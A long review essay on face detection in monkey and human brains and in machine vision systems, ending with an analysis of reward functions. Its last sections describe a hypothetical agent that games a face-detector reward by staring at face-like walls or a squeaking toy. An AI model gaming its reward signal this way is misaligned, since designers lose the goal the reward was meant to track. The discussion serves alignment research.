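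Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, dispute the claim that this research "cracked the code" for recognising individual faces. They point out that researchers had long proposed that many cells share the task, and that the idea of one cell for each face was never a serious rival. They don't dispute the observation that responses rise along an axis, but they question what the axis code adds to theories of recognition.

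A more recent finding affects how to interpret the ramps. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, recorded from face patches in three monkeys while showing them more than a thousand faces and 1,392 objects. In successive 20-millisecond windows, they calculated one axis for each cell from its responses to faces and another from its responses to objects. During the first 100 milliseconds, both axes of a typical face cell pointed in the same direction, from objects towards faces, as a face detector requires.

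Then, in less than 20 milliseconds, the axis for faces changed, while the axis for objects stayed the same. In 62% of the cells in the middle patch, the face axis reversed along the dimensions that best separate faces from objects. The cells also became sensitive to finer differences between faces, and the researchers could identify individual faces more accurately from the cells' activity. The same cells seem to detect a face first and then help to recognise it, as Tsao and Livingstone had said was possible.

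Chang and Tsao averaged each response from 50 to 300 milliseconds, so their axes mix the two stages and may mostly reflect recognition. A ramp in such an average doesn't show that the face detector responds more strongly to exaggerated features, because a feature that raises a cell's response during detection might lower it a moment later. Repeating the test with very large eyes, and analysing only the first 100 milliseconds, would show whether the detection stage has a ramp that continues beyond the natural range.

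### Images evolved to drive a cell

With the cartoons and the 50-dimensional faces, experimenters could test a cell only on features they had chosen. Another method uses the cell's responses to guide the search. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) describes a closed loop between a monkey's neuron, an image generator and a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection. The generator turns lists of numbers into images. The experimenter shows the monkey a set of these images and records how strongly the neuron responds to each. The algorithm keeps the lists behind the most effective images, then mixes and slightly alters them to make the next set. After many rounds, the neuron responds much more strongly to the images than it did to the first set.

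Ponce and colleagues (2019) used this approach to evolve images that made single cells in monkeys respond more strongly than photographs did. These images are therefore supernormal stimuli for a cell. But this claim depends on which photographs the experimenters tested, since another photograph might excite the cell more.

Even for a face cell, the evolved image may not be an exaggerated face. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, the generator can combine contours, spots, colours and textures in an astronomical number of ways, and many of its images don't resemble any particular object. The search selects images only for the firing rate they produce, so the result doesn't have to look like a face if another combination makes the cell fire more. This makes the search an unusually demanding test of a cell, because it can uncover any quirk in the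 cell's response that the generator's images can trigger, not just a response to one chosen exaggeration such as enlarged eyes.

### Extreme caricatures in the human brain

If ramps continue beyond the natural range in humans too, extreme caricatures might produce a very strong response in face regions. Elson, Schluppeck and Johnston (2023), in *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex*, tested this in nine people. They statistically analysed 50 photographs of men's faces to find the main ways the faces varied, then exaggerated each one separately. In a preliminary test, participants moved a slider to the point where a face stopped looking natural. In the scanner, they saw faces at five levels of exaggeration, from slightly below this point to far beyond it.

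The average response of the face regions did not change consistently across the five levels. The response of object-selective regions rose steadily, peaking for the most distorted faces. An extreme caricature therefore seems to activate regions that normally respond most to objects, without activating face regions more than an ordinary face does.

The study had a very small sample of nine people, and the difference between types of region was not quite significant when the analysis included all five levels. There was also a hint of a rise in the right fusiform face area in one comparison between the mildest and most extreme faces. The study is therefore better evidence against a large increase in the face regions than against a small one.

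The result doesn't necessarily contradict *A Flexible Neural Representation of Faces in the Human Brain*, in which the fMRI signal grew as faces departed further from the average. Elson and colleagues note that the faces in earlier studies did not go far beyond the plausible range and that the signal levelled off at a certain distance from the average. Even the mildest faces in their own study were recognisable as individuals, so the response to them may already have been at its maximum.

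The flat response might also arise because some cells fire more as a face is exaggerated while others fire less. An fMRI measurement averages over many neurons, so these changes could cancel out. Suppose half the cells in a region gain 2 spikes per second with each step of exaggeration and half lose 2, all starting from 10 spikes per second. After three steps, half fire at 16 and half at 4, so the average is still 10 even though the pattern of activity has changed a lot. Consistent with this, Elson and colleagues found that the pattern in the right fusiform face area became more reproducible as the caricatures grew stronger.

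But cancellation can't continue indefinitely, because a cell can't fire fewer than zero times a second. After eight steps in this example, the rising cells would reach 26 and the falling cells would have stopped at 0, so the average would be 13. To keep the average flat for the most extreme faces, the rising cells would also have to level off. Elson and colleagues also describe some monkey face cells that later come to respond least to an average face and more to a face that departs from it in any direction. Such responses would add up instead of cancelling.

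A caricature also differs from a face with enlarged eyes. If most cells sensitive to iris size fire more as the irises get larger, as in the monkeys' middle face patch, enlarging the irises should raise the average response even where exaggerating other features does not. Elson and colleagues varied whole faces, so their result doesn't show how human face regions respond to very large eyes.

### Why a strongly driven cell need not mean a strongly seen face

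A face cell's firing rate combines evidence that a face is present with measurements of the face's features. If a cell fires faster as irises grow, the extra spikes may reflect only the larger irises, not stronger evidence of a face. Chang and Tsao's experiment showed that very different pictures can also produce the same firing rate. Freiwald and colleagues found that a cell often reached its maximum rate for several incomplete faces as well as for the complete one.

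A strong response also doesn't always mean that the picture resembles a face. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* reports that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to pictures with little or no shared meaning, such as a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Researchers call a cell a face cell because it responds more on average to faces than to the other pictures they showed, so some of the pictures that drive it may not look like faces to the animal.

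Shi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that strong firing isn't enough to make the cells switch from the detection code to the recognition code. They compared the 100 pictures without faces that drew the strongest firing, which included headless animal bodies, with the 100 faces that drew the weakest. The cells fired 29% more on average to the pictures without faces, but they switched codes only for the faces. Some noisy or partly hidden faces triggered the switch despite drawing weak responses. Illusory faces triggered it only weakly. The switch may therefore be a better sign than firing rate that the brain has accepted a picture as a face, though the monkeys never reported what they saw.

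Experimenters can raise the activity directly with electrical stimulation. Elson and colleagues describe a study in which stimulating the fusiform face area made the faces people were looking at appear to change shape. Stimulation doesn't reproduce the normal pattern of firing, but this result suggests that extra activity can change how a face looks without making it seem more present.

A better test would show an observer the same faint or ambiguous picture many times, so that they sometimes see a face in it and sometimes don't. If a cell fired more when the observer reported a face, its activity would be related to seeing a face and not just to the picture's features. Patients with electrodes already in place could give such reports. Monkeys would first have to learn a way to report faces that they also apply to objects, which the monkeys in Flessert and colleagues' choice test failed to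 do.

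## Machine vision: which systems see faces in things

Researchers can choose every picture that a computer program learns from, whereas they can't control what a person or an animal has seen, except in a few rearing experiments. They can also train otherwise identical programs on different pictures or for different tasks, then compare the programs' errors to learn which kinds of training are enough to make a program mistake objects for faces. This comparison doesn't show that human brains acquired the same errors in the same way.

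### The Viola-Jones detector

*Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) describes a famous early face detector that could process 15 small video frames a second on an ordinary computer of the time. The detector moves square windows of many sizes across a picture and decides at each position whether the window contains a face.

The decision depends on light-dark contrasts between neighbouring rectangles. For each contrast, the program adds up the brightness of the pixels in each rectangle and subtracts one total from the other. A window of 24 by 24 pixels allows about 160,000 such contrasts, far too many to calculate every time, so a learning algorithm selected the ones that best separated faces from other pictures. The first contrast it selected compares the eyes with the upper cheeks, which are usually lighter. The second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose.

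These two contrasts are enough to accept almost every face while rejecting about half of all other windows. The full detector uses them as the first of 38 tests, and drops a window as soon as it fails one. The acceptance rates multiply, so if each of ten tests accepts 99% of faces and 30% of other windows, the series accepts about 90% of faces (0.99¹⁰) but only about six in a million other windows (0.3¹⁰).

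The detector has to be this strict because faces are so rare among windows. On a test set of 130 pictures containing 507 faces, it examined about 75 million windows, or almost 580,000 per picture. An earlier version with a single test wrongly accepted only one window in 14,084, but at that rate it would raise about 41 false alarms per picture, before any merging of overlapping ones. The full detector also traded misses against false alarms. When Viola and Jones set its threshold to allow 10 false alarms across all 130 pictures, it found 76% of the faces. It found 91% with 50 false alarms, and only 94% with 422.

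The Viola-Jones detector is prone to false alarms because it measures only the brightness of rectangular regions. It has no test for skin, hair or depth, so any surface with two dark patches above a lighter band has the contrasts the first test requires. Later tests remove most of these patterns, partly because Viola and Jones trained each test on the false alarms of earlier ones. The remaining errors therefore depend on which non-faces were used in training.

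The detector shares two traits with the biological ones in earlier sections. It usually fails when something covers the eyes but usually succeeds when something covers the mouth. Its first two contrasts also require the eyes to be darker than their surroundings, so a photographic negative would reverse both. Negatives similarly removed newborns' preference for upright faces.

The detector is less susceptible to exaggeration than to false alarms. The program compares each contrast with a threshold and turns the result into a fixed vote. Once the eyes are dark enough to pass the threshold, making them darker doesn't change the vote. An artificial pattern might still get more votes than any real face, but its score can't rise without limit, unlike the discriminating detector's score in the earlier calculation.

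Whether a detection is a false alarm depends on who labels the test pictures. In this test set, faces in line drawings count as faces, but another research group left out the five pictures that contained them.

### A modern detector and 5,000 illusory faces

Most newer detectors are neural networks, which learn their own features instead of selecting them from a fixed list of rectangles. *Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, 2024) tested RetinaFace, one of the most accurate networks at finding real human faces. To collect illusory faces, the researchers searched a database of billions of captioned web images for phrases such as "accidental faces". One annotator drew a box around each illusory face and described it, and they checked the results. The collection, Faces in Things, contains 5,000 images.

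The annotator judged only 47% of the faces to be accidental, so many of the others may have been designed into the objects. The search also favoured images that people had already described as face-like. The collection can therefore be used to test whether a detector makes the same errors as people, but not how often it detects faces where people see none.

Hamilton and colleagues scored RetinaFace by its average precision. The detector attaches a confidence value to every box it draws around a possible face. If the researchers accept only the most confident boxes, most of them will usually be correct, but they will miss many faces. Accepting less confident boxes finds more faces but also lets in more wrong boxes. Precision is the share of accepted boxes that are correct, and average precision combines the results over all these confidence cutoffs, so a score of 7.9% doesn't mean that the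 detector found 7.9% of the illusory faces. In this test a box was correct if it matched an illusory face, so a high score means that the detector is fooled by the same things as people.

The researchers tested two versions of RetinaFace, one built on a small network called MobileNet and the other on a larger one called ResNet50. They then trained each version further on different kinds of face.

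| Further training | Average precision, MobileNet | Average precision, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| None (as supplied) | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

As supplied, both versions largely ignored illusory faces. More training on human faces hardly changed this, so the gain from training on animal faces didn't come from extra training alone. Distorting the training pictures, for example with blur or fog, helped slightly at best. *Diamonds in the Sky* (2026) reports that leading object detectors also fail to recognise the animals that people easily see in clouds.

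Hamilton and colleagues report that training on animal faces closed around half of the gap between training on human faces and training on illusory ones. Their figures support this for ResNet50 (50%) but not for MobileNet (29%).

One suggested explanation is that people see faces in objects partly because their ancestors needed to detect animals, such as a predator looking their way. The animal pictures covered 334 species, so a detector trained on them has to accept a much wider range of colours, textures and shapes. The experiment shows that this broader training also makes the detector find more illusory faces. It can't show that human face detection evolved to be broader for this reason.

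### Are animal faces necessary?

*Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested networks with and without experience of animals. The first experiment used five networks that had learned to recognise objects and animals from pictures with the human faces blurred out. Without changing what these networks had learned, the researchers trained a new output layer to sort pictures into faces and objects. The networks then labelled 13–20% of 300 illusory faces as faces, compared with 5–7% of ordinary objects.

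In a second experiment, the researchers trained the same five network designs on a different set of pictures, with or without animals. The networks trained with animals labelled illusory faces as faces 6 to 13 percentage points more often than they did ordinary objects. Without animals, the difference was 2 to 11 points, and it was no longer statistically significant in two of the five networks. Training on animals therefore seems to make networks somewhat more likely to label illusory faces as faces, but a network can respond to them without it.

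The size of the effect is uncertain. The ordinary objects came from a different collection and weren't matched to the illusory faces, so differences in photographic style could account for part of the effect. The networks in the second experiment were also poor at the task, labelling between 11% and 41% of ordinary objects as faces. Even in the first experiment, every network labelled at least 80% of the illusory faces as objects.

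### Why moderately complex patterns look most like faces

A detector that accepts illusory faces doesn't find them in every textured surface. Hamilton and colleagues explain why with a model of how face-like features might form a face by chance.

A model face detector divides a face into four regions, one each for the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth. A random picture contains four types of feature, one suited to each region. Each type appears *L* times per region on average, independently of the others. The detector signals a face only if every region contains exactly one feature of the right type and none of the three wrong types.

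For events that occur at random with an average of *L*, the Poisson distribution gives a probability of *e*^(−*L*) that none occurs and *L* × *e*^(−*L*) that exactly one occurs. The probability that a single region is correct is therefore

*L* × *e*^(−*L*) × (*e*^(−*L*))³ = *L* × *e*^(−4*L*)

and the probability that all four are correct is

(*L* × *e*^(−4*L*))⁴ = *L*⁴ × *e*^(−16*L*)

Hamilton and colleagues give this result for four features, but their general formula would make the last term *e*^(−12*L*). That formula includes the probability that the three wrong types are absent from each region, but omits the factor *e*^(−*L*) from the probability of finding exactly one feature of the right type. For *M* features, the derivation gives *L*^*M* × *e*^(−*M*²*L*).

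The peak is where the logarithm, 4 ln *L* − 16*L*, has zero slope. That slope is 4/*L* − 16, so the peak is at *L* = 0.25. At that rate, each region contains an average of one feature, counting all types.

| Average number of each feature per region (*L*) | Probability of an illusory face | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 50,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.00007 | 14,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.00002 | 48,000 |
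| 1 | 0.0000001 | 9 million |

These probabilities apply to one position in a picture. Among pictures with 10,000 independent positions, about half would contain at least one illusory face at the peak rate, but only about 1 in 900 would when *L* = 1.

The probability falls after the peak only because the detector rejects faces with extra features. If it needed at least one correct feature in each region and ignored everything else, the probability would be (1 − *e*^(−*L*))⁴, which keeps rising towards 1 as *L* increases, and the detector would find faces all over a cluttered picture. The model's rule is probably too strict, since a real face can have freckles or glasses, but some penalty for clutter is necessary to produce a peak.

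Hamilton and colleagues reach a similar prediction with a model that has no separate features. The model builds each random picture from patterns that range from coarse to fine, and compares the strength of each pattern with its strength in a template of a face. Coarse patterns alone can't form a convincing face. Finer patterns add detail, but each one also has to match the template by chance. Illusory faces should therefore tend to resemble real ones in coarse layout and differ in fine detail.

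To test the prediction, the researchers showed 14 people pictures of random visual noise at nine levels of complexity, from large, soft blobs to fine grain. Each person viewed 90 pictures three times and reported how many faces they saw in each, from zero to nine. They reported the most faces at medium complexity. The researchers' retrained versions of RetinaFace, run on 5,000 noise pictures, also detected the most faces at medium complexity, as did the Viola-Jones detector.

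Another possible explanation is that people can't see the finest patterns well. Two more people saw the pictures at half the size, which changed how visible each level was, and their results followed a similar trend. Two people are too few to settle the matter, but the peak in the machines' results makes it less likely that human eyesight fully explains the findings. People also didn't seem to have given up on the finest pictures, because they still spent time searching them.

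The experiment supports the general idea of a peak but not the details of either model. Nobody counted the eye-like or mouth-like features in the noise, so the results can't show whether the peak was at *L* = 0.25. The participants also knew they were supposed to look for faces. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses "pareidolia" in a different sense, for spatial patterns other than faces that certain networks impose on noise.

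### Learning about faces, objects or both

The experiments so far varied the pictures a network learned from, but Gupta and Dobs also varied the task. They trained five networks with the same design, using photographs of 1,714 people and of 423 kinds of object. One network learned both to identify the people and to categorise the objects, and two others each learned only one of these tasks. A fourth categorised objects but treated all faces as a single category, and the fifth identified people but treated all objects as a single category. None saw illusory faces in training.

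The researchers then gave each network a new output with two options, "face" and "object", and briefly retrained its last layers on 1,000 faces and 1,000 objects. To find which parts of 32 illusory faces affected the output, they covered one small area at a time and measured the change. The table shows the share of the "eye" and "mouth" areas that supported each answer, from 0 to 1.

| What the network had learned | "Eyes": support for "face" and for "object" | "Mouth": support for "face" and for "object" |
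|---|---|---|
| People's identities and object categories | 0.72 and much lower | 0.67 and much lower |
| Object categories | 0.42 and 0.56 | 0.64 and 0.37 |
| Object categories, with faces as one category | 0.52 and 0.50 | 0.65 and 0.30 |
| People's identities, with objects as one category | 0.48 and 0.53 | 0.63 and 0.35 |
| People's identities | 0.46 and 0.52 | 0.49 and 0.50 |

Only the network trained on both full tasks relied clearly more on the "eyes" when it answered "face" than when it answered "object". Earlier work suggests that people also rely mostly on the eyes, so Gupta and Dobs conclude that human face pareidolia may be a by-product of learning to recognise both individual people and many kinds of object.

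This conclusion is plausible, but the table shows that the networks differ less sharply than it implies. Three of the other four used the "mouth" when they classified an object as a face, so they also responded to something face-like. Only the network trained solely to identify people used neither the "eyes" nor the "mouth". The study also had just one network for each kind of training, and two networks with the same training can rely on different features. Repeating the training several times would show whether the reliance on eyes is a dependable result.

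Covering parts of a picture also doesn't show whether their arrangement matters. Shuffling the parts, as Sharma and colleagues did in their study of monkeys, would test that.

Other results from the same networks suggest that learning about objects matters more than learning about individual people. Gupta and Dobs compared how each network grouped the pictures of faces, illusory faces and objects with how human brain activity grouped them. The three networks that had learned object categories matched the brain best, with peak correlations of 0.13 or 0.14, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for the other two. Learning people's identities as well as object categories did not improve the match, although the researchers had expected it to. The network that had learned only identities separated real faces most sharply from illusory ones. A system trained on faces and little else may therefore be harder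 to fool with an object.

Networks can become sensitive to illusory faces without learning any labels. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, studied eight self-supervised networks, which learn to represent a picture similarly even when it is cropped or otherwise altered. About 3.6% of the units in the layer they examined were face-selective, and in every network these units responded more to illusory faces than to matched objects. An untrained network with the same design had no reliably face-selective units, so the sensitivity came from learning. The training pictures did include some faces, though, because photographs of objects often have people in them.

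The same units responded much less consistently to simplified faces. Only one of the eight networks responded significantly more to cartoon faces than to objects, and four responded less. Four networks responded more to eyes shown alone than to objects, and three responded less. In the 32 people whom Janini and Cichy scanned, the fusiform face area responded more to both cartoons and eyes than to objects. A machine that shares one human error, such as responding to face-like peppers, may therefore not share a closely related one, such as responding to big-eyed cartoons.

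### Asking vision-language models what they see

RetinaFace can only mark a face or leave the picture unmarked. Vision-language models, which combine pictures with text, can also be asked what kind of face a picture contains. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) asked several models to classify the faces in the Faces in Things collection as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other.

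They first ran a standard detector, RetinaFace, on the same pictures. It found a face in 51 of 4,522 regions that contained an illusory face, or 1.1%. The score of 7.9% in the earlier test is consistent with this, because average precision also gives credit for low-confidence boxes and the two studies used different versions of the detector.

According to the collection's labels, 3,408 of the illusory faces looked like something other than a human. When Chen and colleagues described each answer option as a kind of face, such as "a human face" or "an animal face", LLaVA-1.5 (56%), Qwen2-VL (51%) and the larger of two versions of CLIP (45%) still labelled about half of these faces "human". The smaller CLIP labelled 15% of them "human", and SmolVLM 5%. LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM write their answers, while CLIP selects the description that best matches the picture.

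Chen and colleagues suggest that some models treat a face as human by default, because captions on the web mostly use the word "face" for people. They write that people read these faces as non-human, but the labels came from a single annotator, who had a longer list of options to choose from. Some of the disagreements may reflect that person's judgment.

### Scrambled and blank pictures

A model might answer "human" because of a face-like layout, but it might also do so because of the object's colours or texture, something about the photograph, or a tendency to give that answer whatever the picture shows. To separate these causes, Chen and colleagues made three control pictures from each of 400 photographs. The background control was a piece of the same photograph with no illusory face. The scrambled control contained the face-like region cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, which kept most of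 its colours and texture but destroyed the layout. The blank control was a plain patch in the region's average colour. The table shows how often each model answered "human".

| Model | Illusory face | Background | Scrambled | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51% | 52% | 59% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CLIP, smaller version | 19% | 28% | 86% | 31% |
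| CLIP, larger version | 44% | 50% | 87% | 87% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL reported human faces in objects at similar rates, but the controls showed that only LLaVA-1.5 responded to the layout. Its rate fell by more than half when the region was scrambled and to zero when the patch was blank, while Qwen2-VL's rate rose in both cases. In signal detection terms, Qwen2-VL had a strong bias towards "human" and no sensitivity to the illusory face.

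SmolVLM shows the opposite combination. It seldom answered "human", but when it did, the image was almost always an intact illusory face. It also labelled 93% of photographs of real people "human", so its low rate doesn't mean it failed to recognise human faces.

In further tests, Chen and colleagues traced Qwen2-VL's answer to the text of the question. The model still answered "human" when they supplied no picture, even after they moved "human" to the end of the list. When asked to describe 20 blank patches, it described a person every time, for example one standing in a room with a white wall. This means the error doesn't come only from having to choose from a list.

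CLIP's high rates for scrambled pictures have a different cause. It always selects the closest description, with no threshold that a picture must pass to count as a face, and "none of the above" describes nothing that a picture could resemble. It therefore labels a scrambled pepper as whichever kind of face it matches best, however poor the match. The tile edges weren't responsible, since CLIP also labelled blurred pictures, which had none, "human" at least 84% of the time.

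### How the wording changes the errors

Chen and colleagues also changed the question while keeping the pictures the same. When they listed only the names of the options, without mentioning faces, LLaVA-1.5 labelled 11% of the illusory faces and 12% of the blank patches "human". When they described the options as kinds of face, the rates were 59% and 0%. When they added that the picture might contain a face-like pattern, and widened "human" to include human-like patterns, the rates rose to 96% and 100%. Only with the second wording did the model label illusory faces "human" more often than blank patches.

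A wider definition of "human" could reasonably cover more illusory faces, but not a blank patch. Qwen2-VL changed just as abruptly, labelling none of the blank patches "human" when given only the option names and all of them once the descriptions mentioned faces.

CLIP's results improved when Chen and colleagues gave it four descriptions of each option, including concrete ones for "other", such as household objects without a face. Both versions of CLIP then selected "human" more often for illusory faces than for any of the controls, and never for a blank patch. The researchers credit mainly the new descriptions of "other". But they had also rewritten the descriptions of "human", one of which now mentioned two eyes and a mouth, so this comparison can't show how much each change helped.

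The models that write answers are small, and much stronger ones now exist, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often today's best systems make such errors. On the same collection of pictures, the measured rate of seeing faces in things ranged from about 1% for RetinaFace to 96% for LLaVA-1.5 with the most suggestive question. RetinaFace was trained to find real human faces, so it is correct to ignore a face-like pepper. LLaVA-1.5 had to choose among descriptions that nearly all mentioned faces. For any system, the rate can be interpreted only alongside the system's training, the question and the results for pictures without a face.

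Tests on ordinary photographs could easily miss Qwen2-VL's tendency to label blank patches "human", because it correctly gave that label to all 400 photographs of real people. The fault would matter if such a model screened photographs for people. It would matter even more if the model's answers were used to reward a learning agent, which might then collect the reward by facing a bare wall.

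## What happens when a face detector supplies an agent's reward

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the pictures and measured how a face detector responded, but an agent that moves around chooses what to look at. If a face detector supplies its reward, the agent will tend to look at whatever makes the detector respond most, whether or not a person is there.

Such agents learn by *reinforcement learning*. After each step, a piece of code called the reward function gives the agent a number, and the agent gradually learns to repeat actions that led to high numbers. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out how much depends on this small piece of code. A program that gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing becomes very good at winning, but if the programmer swaps the signs, it becomes very good at losing.

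### Byrnes's proposal for social reward

Byrnes studies hypothetical "brain-like" AI, which would reach general intelligence with algorithms similar to the brain's. On this view, the brain also has a reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and sometimes leads people to be compassionate and follow social norms. Byrnes therefore suggests figuring out how human social rewards work and using them as a starting point for a brain-like AI's reward function.

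Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) sketches how these rewards might work. It divides the brain into a part that learns everything from scratch, mainly the cortex, and a part that the genes specify in advance, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genes can't contain an instruction such as "feel bad when your friend is sad", because learning determines which neurons in the cortex come to represent the friend or the sadness.

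Byrnes gets around the difficulty with crude innate detectors that respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and other signs of a *conspecific*, a member of the same species. Suppose a friend called Zoe walks in. The face detector responds and switches on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. An orienting response turns the eyes and attention to Zoe, so the cortex is occupied with her rather than a daydream. Learned predictors then associate thoughts of her with the flag, which can later come on when Zoe is only being thought about. The flag also briefly reduces attention to one's own bodily feelings. Any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is therefore probably Zoe's, and if she seems pleased and counts as a friend, the result is a reward.

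In this account the face detector helps determine when someone else's apparent feelings can produce a reward, rather than producing the reward directly. Byrnes also expects the detectors to make mistakes, since they respond to fairly simple patterns of blobs and movement. An innate spider detector, for example, would respond to centipedes and miss a motionless spider with an odd shape.

Byrnes is much more confident about the detectors than about the reward circuits. The main argument for the detectors is that nearly all animals behave differently towards their own kind, for instance when they mate, fight or care for young, so they need some way to recognize their own kind. This is a good argument for some detector of an animal's own kind, but not for an inborn face detector. Byrnes tentatively places the visual detectors in the superior colliculus, where, as an earlier section described,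 the face signal depends on the visual cortex, at least in adult monkeys. Even if Byrnes is wrong about the brain, someone could still build the same arrangement into a machine.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) considers using person detectors to supply an agent's reward. Byrnes would keep two kinds of social reward. "Sympathy Reward" makes an agent pleased when its friends seem happy, and "Approval Reward" makes it pleased when they think well of it. Byrnes would leave out two others, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights. Programmers could build the person detectors with ordinary machine learning. The agent would watch many videos of people and talk to live humans.

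The same post adds that paying attention to people should probably be at least somewhat rewarding in itself for the agent. This part of the plan is the most vulnerable to illusory and exaggerated faces, because the detector's output would lead almost directly to reward.

Byrnes treats the training set-up and the tests as open problems. A simulated world would be a sensible place to start, since its programmers always know whether a partner is really present and can compare this with the rewards the agent collects.

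### Reward without a partner

Let *D* be the face detector's output and *C* the agent's contact with a partner at each step. The designers want the agent to have a high total of *C*, but they can't measure contact directly, so they reward it with *D*, and it learns to increase the total of *D*. In ordinary scenes, *D* and *C* usually rise and fall together. Once the agent finds something that gives a high *D* with no partner present, it can increase *D* without increasing *C*.

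*We need a field of Reward Function Design* draws a parallel with honesty. A penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, because the reward function can't respond to a lie it doesn't detect. Likewise, a reward for being with people is in practice a reward for triggering the person detector.

Even a perfectly accurate face detector can't tell an agent whether a social partner is present. It could reward the agent for looking at a portrait, and that response would arguably be correct, because a portrait does contain a face.

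An agent can learn to exploit a face detector's errors without understanding that the detector is wrong. It might come across a wall with a face-like stain, receive reward, and become slightly more likely to return. Each visit strengthens the habit. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), a companion post, Byrnes describes the general problem that training tends to fit an agent's motivations to the reward function so closely that the agent exploits the function's errors.

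This outcome isn't certain. The agent may never come across the stain. Agents that plan ahead also judge a plan by a learned estimate of its value, which can disagree with the reward function. Byrnes gives the example of a person who avoids a drug that would be rewarding because they expect to become addicted. An agent that had already learned to value its caregiver might avoid the wall in the same way. This protection is fragile, because one accidental visit would start to raise the wall's estimated value.

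People have reasons to fool their own detectors too. *Social drives 1* (2025) argues that a suffering friend is unpleasant to watch, so people may benefit from a miss, either by looking away or by no longer seeing the sufferer as a person. Byrnes thinks that people could also benefit from false alarms, but considers this a smaller and stranger effect. It would be the main effect for an agent that earns reward from every face, because each false alarm would add reward while a miss could only lose it.

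### An invented example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an agent lives in a simulated house with a caregiver who is in the room 30% of the time. One wall has a pattern that looks like a face, and another has an exaggerated texture with enormous dark "eyes". The agent settles in front of one thing and looks at it whenever that thing is present.

| What the agent looks at | Detector's score | Time available | Average reward per step | Responsiveness | Average reward if multiplied by responsiveness |
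|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver | 0.8 | 30% | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.216 |
| Wall pattern | 0.7 | 100% | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerated texture | 1.5 | 100% | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Responsive toy | 0.6 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The wall pattern gives almost three times as much reward as the caregiver, despite its lower detector score, because it is always in view. The caregiver would give more reward than the wall only if present more than 87.5% of the time (0.875 × 0.8 = 0.70). The texture would give more reward than the caregiver even if the caregiver never left. So an illusory face can give more reward than a real one merely by being available more often, whereas an exaggerated face can do so when both are in view. Capping the score at 0.8, the caregiver's own, would remove the texture's higher score but not its constant availability.

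An agent that can move freely would do slightly better than one that stays put. If it could choose only between the caregiver and the wall pattern, it would watch the caregiver for 30 steps out of every 100 and the wall for the other 70. It would earn 24 + 49 = 73 units of reward, compared with 70 for staying at the wall, and would lose no contact with the caregiver. But because it gains only three units by watching the caregiver, it would do better to stay at the wall if the trip there and back took five steps without reward.

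The designers could try multiplying the detector's score by a measure of responsiveness, such as how much more often something happens after the agent acts than when the agent does nothing. If the caregiver answers 95% of the agent's calls and speaks 5% of the time when the agent doesn't call, the responsiveness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A wall does nothing in either case, so it scores 0. A film of a caregiver also scores 0, because the caregiver in it speaks just as often whether or not the agent calls. Of the first three options, only the caregiver would then give any reward.

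The designers' choice to multiply the detector's score by responsiveness matters because adding them would let one strong feature make up for a missing one. With addition, the caregiver would average (0.8 + 0.9) × 0.3 = 0.51, still less than the wall's 0.70. Gull chicks seem to add up the features of the red rod in the same way.

A toy with a simple face that squeaks whenever the agent touches it defeats the new reward. Its face scores lower than the wall pattern, but the toy is always there and nearly always responds, so it gives more than two and a half times as much reward as the caregiver. Even a face score of 0.24 would be enough for the toy to outdo the caregiver. A mirror might also defeat the reward if the agent's own body has a face, since a reflection responds to every movement.

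### Which form of Goodhart's law?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can stop tracking its target once someone optimises the proxy. It describes a "regulator" who has a goal but can act only on a metric. Here the designers are the regulator, contact with a partner is the goal, and the detector's output is the metric.

By their definition, a Goodhart effect occurs only when optimisation breaks the relationship between goal and metric, so a false alarm alone doesn't count. An agent that learns to seek out three blobs because its face detector rewards them shows the effect, while a newborn that turns towards the blobs has only made an error.

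*Regressional Goodhart* is the simplest form. The metric equals the goal plus random error, so selecting high values of the metric also selects large errors. If the goal and the error both average zero and vary by the same amount, half of any high score is error on average. An agent that searches a house for high face scores will therefore find some sockets and stains among the real faces. This model fits illusory faces only loosely, because they aren't random errors. They share a layout, and one that fools the detector once will fool it again, so the agent can keep returning to the same error.

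*Embedded Agency* (2019) says this form seems the easiest to beat, using Bayes' rule. The designers could estimate how often each score comes from a real partner and give less reward for doubtful scores. But their estimates would come from ordinary scenes, and once the agent spends its days at the wall, most of its scores of 0.7 come from the wall.

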